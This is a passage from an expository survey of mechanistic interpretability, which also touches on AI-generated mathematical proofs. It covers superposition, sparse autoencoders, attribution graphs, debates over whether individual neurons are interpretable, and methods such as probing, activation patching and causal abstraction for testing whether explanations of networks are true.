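Marcus's better argument comes from how developers train these models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct mathematical answers and code, which a program could check. A model may therefore reason well in prose partly because exact checkers corrected it millions of times during training. Most leading companies disclose too little about training for outsiders to tell how much of the ability comes from these checks.

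### Proof and understanding

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a measure of understanding because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI will produce many answers without that process.

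Early reactions to the proofs bear them out so far. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, accepts the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and told the Associated Press, "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of OpenAI's papers explains routine set-up at length, then introduces its crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. The Lean version did not help with this.

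Gowers did not sign, partly because some mathematicians care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never digested, so Nguyen sees a verified machine proof as one more tool. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but notes that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. As a remedy, Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) suggests giving academic credit for new explanations that show why an argument takes the form it does.

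Nguyen's argument holds for using a theorem, but it doesn't address the medallists' worry about where the next ideas will come from. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem for which the hard part was finding the right definitions, and the proof was straightforward after that. Machine proofs may also contain such ideas. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which suggests that the models produced a general method as well as a list of answers.

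A formal proof also makes it easier to look for those ideas. Claude's Lean version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in September 2026 after 11 days, uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. The code records how these theorems depend on one another. A mathematician can delete an assumption, rerun the checker and see exactly which steps fail, but somebody still has to work out which few theorems contain the main ideas.

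## Features and circuits inside neural networks

A trained network poses much the same problem as a very long machine proof, because researchers don't know which combinations of its weights and activations are meaningful. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the network's behaviour in terms of its parts and their connections, and the hardest step has been choosing the parts. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped to propose the field's main way of choosing them attacked it.

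### Three claims from 2020

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues set out the programme in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of Google's 2014 image classifier InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Networks contain features, properties of the input that people can recognise, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head. A feature corresponds to a direction among the activations, which may be a single neuron.
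2. The weights connect features into circuits, which carry out computations that people can follow.
3. Similar features and circuits recur in different networks.

One circuit detects cars. The car neuron has positive weights from a window detector in the upper part of its field of view and negative ones in the lower part. The pattern is reversed for a wheel detector. The weights amount to a rule for detecting windows above wheels, so an upside-down car should activate the neuron less. This prediction could fail, which makes the circuit a small theory in the sense used here.

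In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the ideas behind the 2020 programme to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on networks that spread a concept over several units, and to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's 2014 visualisations, which showed that early layers of an image network detect edges. The 2020 programme added the aim of explaining a whole network this way.

### Addition on a circle

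The most complete explanation so far is of a very small network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of its input. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but here it is a number. Attention steps copy information from one token's vector to another's, and layers of neurons called MLPs process each vector separately. Nanda's transformer had one attention step and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and eventually added the rest almost perfectly.

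The network places the numbers on circles. If 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around one circle, neighbours are 3.19° apart, so 60 lies at 191° and 70 at 223°. These angles add up to 414°, a full turn plus 54°, which is where 17 lies. A transformer has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can use the points' coordinates instead. Let ω = 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle from 0 to 113.

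1. The network represents the inputs a and b by cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb.
2. The attention step and the MLP layer multiply and combine these to get the coordinates of the sum:

   cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

   sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

3. The output layer gives every possible answer c the score

   cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc

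The right answer scores 1 and all others score less. With a single circle, however, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

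Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and activations. To test the explanation, they removed one of the five frequencies, which made the predictions worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies made the predictions slightly better, so the network's correct answers did not depend on some further mechanism.

Results on this task support the third founding claim less well. Circles recur across these networks, but networks with different random starting weights use different frequencies. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that fairly small changes to the design can also produce a circuit with a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

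### Why neurons seemed to mix meanings

InceptionV1 also contained neurons that were hard to explain. The best-known one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they appear to have several unrelated meanings. Neurons in early language models looked even harder to explain. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, according to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

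The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2022 with a toy model. It squeezes n features, x, into a smaller number of dimensions, h, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

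The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for the first feature and always guess the average for the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8. The output for x₁ is then 0.8, and ReLU changes the output for x₂ from −0.8 to 0, so both are right. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, and both outputs are wrong.

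Sharing therefore causes errors only when the features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p and, when present, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The expected error is p/3 − p²/4 with a reserved dimension and p²/3 with a shared one.

| Chance that each feature is present | Error, reserved dimension | Error, shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
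| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Below about 57%, sharing is better. Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the drawback of sharing with a pentagon of everyday concepts, in which "dog" and "heart" together might be mistaken for "apple".

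Most features of text are rare, since few sentences concern any given city or disease. Large networks also have room for far more features than the toy model suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition would therefore be useful to a network, though this does not establish that the cat-and-car neuron is an example of it.

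### Sparse autoencoders

If the features overlap, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting a vector of activations, x, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line computes how strongly each dictionary feature is present. The second adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, to rebuild the original activations. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and, weighted by λ, the total strength of the features, so that most features are zero for any one input. The columns of W_dec must have length 1. Otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

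In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and obtained thousands of features, many of them far easier to name than the neurons. One responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. In 2024 their group extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* recounts that when the researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

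Barez and colleagues review several known defects of the dictionary. Some entries never activate, and others duplicate one another. The penalty also shrinks the estimates of feature strength. With λ at 0.2, a feature whose true strength is 1 gets a value of 0.9, because lowering the value to 0.9 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Later designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

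Three other defects make it doubtful that the entries are the network's own parts.

- Splitting: a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, so the number of parts depends partly on the size the researcher chose.
- Absorption: a specific feature may take over part of a general one. David Chanin and colleagues found in 2024 that a feature for words starting with a certain letter could fail to activate on particular words that start with it.
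- Instability: Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries, only about 30% of the features matched.

Absorption follows from the autoencoder's loss, which includes a sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word *short*" are two directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing between them, with strength √2, reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors storing "starts with S" inside the feature for "short" and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. Someone who read only the general feature's typical examples would describe it correctly for most words but wrongly for "short".

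According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024–2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and a feature that had seemed to mean "God" might also activate on text with no logical connection to religion. This instability resembles Locatello and colleagues' result that observations alone do not determine the factors behind an image. An autoencoder adds the assumption that features are sparse, but in practice this is not enough to determine a single dictionary.

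### Tracing a chain of facts

An autoencoder describes activations at one place in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can substitute it for the layer and follow the connections between features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one, which shortens chains that would otherwise repeat the same feature from layer to layer.

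Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, together with the input tokens, the possible outputs and error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. With the attention patterns held fixed as they were on that prompt, the direct contribution of one feature to another is

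contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting the two

These contributions add up, so the researchers can rank them and remove the small ones until the graph is readable.

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded on another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step and did not simply recall an association between Dallas and Austin.

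Another graph showed how the model continued a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The model activated features for "rabbit" at the line break, before writing a line that ended with that word. TIME reports that the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

Such examples are selected from a larger set of attempts, and Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs don't show how the model computed its attention patterns, and they describe a substitute for the model in which transcoders replace the MLPs. For an 18-layer test model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graphs for individual prompts reduce this problem by adding error terms, but nobody can interpret those terms.

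### Cammarata's challenge

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that studying a network through a second one had been largely unnecessary. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its main claim is that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that he and others had misread the original evidence for superposition.

He began with the cat-and-car neuron. After looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, he concluded that it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and round shapes suppress it. These extra cases matter more than the description, because almost any two pictures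 have something in common. A V-shape detector should also respond to Vs that are neither cats nor cars, as this neuron does.

The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now reports that none of them do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

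In place of superposition, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron started by detecting "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call its triggers unrelated. The idea could be used to explain too much, since a determined observer could probably link most pairs of concepts by some chain. But it also predicts the order in which the triggers should appear, which anyone can check with copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata says the prediction holds wherever he has looked.

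His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements, later devised to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. By his account, neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the small versions should have packed unrelated things together.

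This counts against superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1's neurons, but overlapping directions are still needed elsewhere. Each MLP neuron in a language model adds its own direction to a token's vector. Qwen3-32B, one of the models Cammarata examined, has about 1.6 million such neurons, but its vectors have only 5,120 dimensions, so the neurons' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Even if every neuron had a single clear function, the vectors that carry information between layers would still have to hold many features in overlapping directions.

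### Counting readable neurons

The numbers that attracted most attention compare an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 with his recent preliminary audits.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Neurons examined | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 | Sample of neuron "poles" |
| Requirement | Description predicts activations, with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
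| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The three percentages measure different things. In 2023 one language model wrote a description of each neuron, a model used that description to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. A correlation of 0.7 means the description accounts for about half the variation. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test, for example because the description does not specify how strongly the neuron will respond. The result also depends on which model writes the descriptions. Part of the rise from 1.7% to 70% presumably reflects better AI tools, but how much is unknown until someone applies the same test to both sets of explanations.

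Cammarata also counts a different unit in Qwen3-32B. Its neurons multiply two quantities, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and he counts these two ends, or poles, separately. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. He found that about another 7% of poles had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

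Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times also reports a concern that people may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a different role when it fires with another neuron.

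Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), answers the first objection better than the second. It groups a neuron's activations by the other neurons that cause them and use them, rather than by whether the triggering texts look alike. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. The paper also accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

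They then had AI agents write descriptions and tested what these could predict. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the alternative was random text, which made the task easier. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. Models also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. The predictions work best for strong activations, and the descriptions are less informative about what a neuron does when it responds weakly.

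Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measures how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

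The reply also questions the original figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Another expert processes every token, but Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though a better ranking reduces this to 12%. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for a single token is far more complicated than the five circles of modular addition, and it supports Nanda's doubt about completeness. However, neither result shows that individual neurons are hard to understand.

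Other groups had independently reached parts of Cammarata's conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. It promotes "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

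That result is stronger evidence against arbitrary mixing than the audits are. A neuron always adds the same direction to a token's vector, scaled by a positive or negative amount. If it stood for two unrelated concepts, it would tend to promote both whenever it fired, and Shone and Dunlap rarely saw this. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is spread across them but can still be interpreted.

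### Simpler networks, pieces of weights and curved features

Another option is to train networks that are easier to interpret. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights had to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. One model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit first detects a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, hosts the project.

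At the same loss, the circuits in these models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Sutton's argument applies, because a developer who spent that computation on an ordinary network would get a far more capable one. The method also explains the new network rather than an existing one, which may do the same task differently.

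Parameter decomposition starts from an existing network and divides up its weights. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues' 2025 version writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

The piece c responds to one direction in the layer's input, v_c, and writes to one direction in its output, u_c. Any matrix has endless decompositions like this, so the method needs a further requirement to choose among them. For each input, a small trained network estimates how much every piece matters. The researchers then shrink the pieces judged unimportant by random amounts, and train the decomposition to keep the output the same while needing as few pieces as possible. Each piece is therefore a part of the mechanism that can be removed without changing the output when the input doesn't require it. An autoencoder feature has no such guarantee, because it is trained only to help rebuild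 activations.

The early tests used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., Goodfire, May 2026) applies the approach to language models.

All these methods look for straight directions, but some features are curved. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. No single direction can express a position on the circle. A sparse autoencoder would tend to represent it with separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and lose the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar curve to track how many characters it has written in a line, so that it can break the line in time.

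In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes vision models in which "rabbit" occupies a multidimensional region, with the ears in one place and the face in another. In a video of a walking wolf, the activations in the corresponding region move as the animal does. Balsam doubts that one method will suit every part of a model. He suggests analyzing MLP layers through their neurons, the vectors passed between layers with methods that find multidimensional regions, and attention with parameter decomposition.

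## Testing whether an explanation of a network is true

Whether researchers describe a network through its neurons, its autoencoder features or pieces of its weights, they still have to test whether the description is true or only sounds plausible. Networks are unusually well suited to such tests because an experimenter can read every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. Even so, incompatible explanations can pass many of the standard tests.

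### Reading information out of a network

A common first step is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network does not compute or use that property. If a probe can tell from one layer whether a film review is favourable, the layer may only have passed on information that was already in the review. Similarly, a layer that carries the words of a sentence also carries the number of letters in each word, whether or not any later layer uses it.

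*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a successful probe can mean little. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses, because they had not corrected for testing so many points at once. Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights and trained probes on its activations to classify film reviews. The probes did better than chance, probably because even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern. A probe can then learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews.

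They then compared the trained BERT with 20 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts a stricter definition of representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can make the network misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, experimenters can remove the information and see whether performance falls. To test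 the third, they insert the information from another input and check whether the network makes the predicted mistake. Li's Othello network passed a test of this kind when editing its internal representation of the board changed its moves.

### Copying a value from one run to another

Activation patching is the standard way to make such an insertion. A well-known experiment uses it to study how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The experiment has four steps.

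1. Run the model on this sentence and record how much higher it scores "Juana" than "Kristi". Suppose the difference is 3.
2. Run it on the same sentence with Juana as the giver, and save its activations. The difference is now −3.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the output of one component with the value saved from the second run.
4. Measure the difference again. If it has dropped from 3 to 1, the patch has moved the answer a third of the way towards "Kristi".

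The two sentences differ only in who gives the mango, so patching can show only how the model handles that fact. A component that does the same thing in both runs will seem irrelevant even if the model needs it to answer.

Kevin Wang and colleagues used experiments of this kind to find a circuit for the task. Each attention step in GPT-2 small consists of 12 heads that work in parallel and copy different information between tokens. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice. A second group uses their output to steer later heads, called "name movers", away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. Mechanistic Validity's *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* suggests also checking that this organisation exists in the weights, because that check would not depend on the choice of sentences.

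Redundancy can hide a component's role. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, switching off one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, they found that backup heads took over. Tom McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in other language models in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

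### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching shows that a component matters, but an explanation also has to specify what the component computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. The algorithm explains the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have corresponding effects.

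Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y, stores S in a certain neuron, and then adds z. To test this, take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the first input and 9 for the second. Running the first input with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The experimenter then does the same in the network, copying the neuron's activation from the second run into the first. The result depends on what the neuron holds:

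| Content of the neuron | Network's output after the copy |
|---|---|
| x + y, as the hypothesis says | 12 |
| y + z | 13 |
| x alone | 9 |
| The complete sum | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Without the copy, all five networks output 6, so their ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues call the copy an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, a neuron that holds y + z scores 6.7% when tested as if it held x + y, because the outputs sometimes match by coincidence.

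The value may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds S + z and another holds S − z. They hold 6 and 0 in the first run and 16 and 2 in the second. Copying only one neuron's activation from the second run into the first does not produce the correct output, 12. But half their sum is S and half their difference is z, so the experimenter can convert the first run's activations into these coordinates, replace S with 9, its value in the second run, and convert back. The neurons then hold 12 and 6, and the network outputs 12. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a suitable change of coordinates, usually a rotation.

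Researchers can test every intervention on a tiny network, but only a sample of them on a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to run the network on one input while replacing its two intermediate values with values from two others. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

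### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of the same network can get a perfect score. Consider a network that stores x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them all at once. A change of coordinates can isolate x + y, and replacing that value always gives the result predicted by the algorithm that adds x and y first. Another change of coordinates isolates y + z, and the algorithm that adds y and z first also scores 100%. The first test shows that the output depends on x and y only through their sum, but not that the network computes that sum as a separate step.

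In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct answer when the rest was removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

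A neuron can have several interpretations because somebody has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron computes "or", and if only those above 0.7 do, it computes "and".

Starting from algorithms instead did not solve the problem. XOR can be written as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". These formulas use different intermediate steps, yet both had perfect interchange accuracy in the same network. In total, the two formulas fitted the network in 159 ways.

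As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These numbers are lower bounds, because the researchers tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. Large models learn far more tasks, which might reduce the number further, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

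### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping used to change coordinates can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The most important of the theorem's other conditions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can then do the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. It can identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

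Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models use a particular algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named and outputs the other name. When neural networks were used to map the models' activations to the algorithm's variables, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A score of 100% with such mappings is therefore not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

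Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. For many models, the scores were about as good for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests the autoencoders were recovering regularities of the text that a random network preserves.

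The features themselves differed, however. In random networks they mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found far more meaningful structure in chess networks with trained weights than in those with random weights. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore an objection to the usual score, and it leaves open how many of a trained model's features reflect something it has learned.

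### Stricter tests

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only simple mappings. When Sutter and colleagues used rotations and similar linear maps, the indirect-object algorithm fitted well only after the model had learned the task, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. With the flexible mapping, the score had been nearly 100% from the start. But the score with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map too may have done part of the task. Linear maps also don't rule out the rival explanations of the network that adds three numbers at once, and they would miss information stored non-linearly, which Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in some recurrent networks.

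Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that even a linear patch can mislead, because it can activate a normally dormant pathway and so change the output as predicted for the wrong reason. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still help predict and control the model. This defence is reasonable if the goal is control, but it does not establish how the model produces its answers when no one intervenes.

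A second remedy is to test the mapping on interventions unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained only new names. A mapping that had captured a general variable for who gives the mango should have worked with new names too. As with distribution shift, the held-out examples have to differ from the training examples in ways that test whether the mapping generalizes.

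Comparison with random networks is a third option. Méloux and colleagues' *Dead Salmons* paper gives a general version, in which one applies the same method to the trained network and to many randomised ones and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, a trained one that beats them all gets p = 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The method works for probes, circuits and most other explanations. But it is only a minimum requirement, as Méloux and colleagues say, because a network can differ from a random one and still not work the way the explanation claims.

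The most demanding test of an explanation is to use it to prove how accurate the network is. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. For four numbers between 0 and 63, one can prove a network's accuracy by running all 16.8 million inputs, but an explanation allows a shorter proof. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, one can calculate from the weights how far that attention must exceed the rest, and so guarantee the right answer for many inputs at once. An explanation that misdescribes the weights may make the proof fail or the guaranteed accuracy very low, but it cannot produce a false guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The approach is hard to extend to large models because a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the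 explanation leaves out, and these small unexplained errors add up.

### Attempts to set common standards

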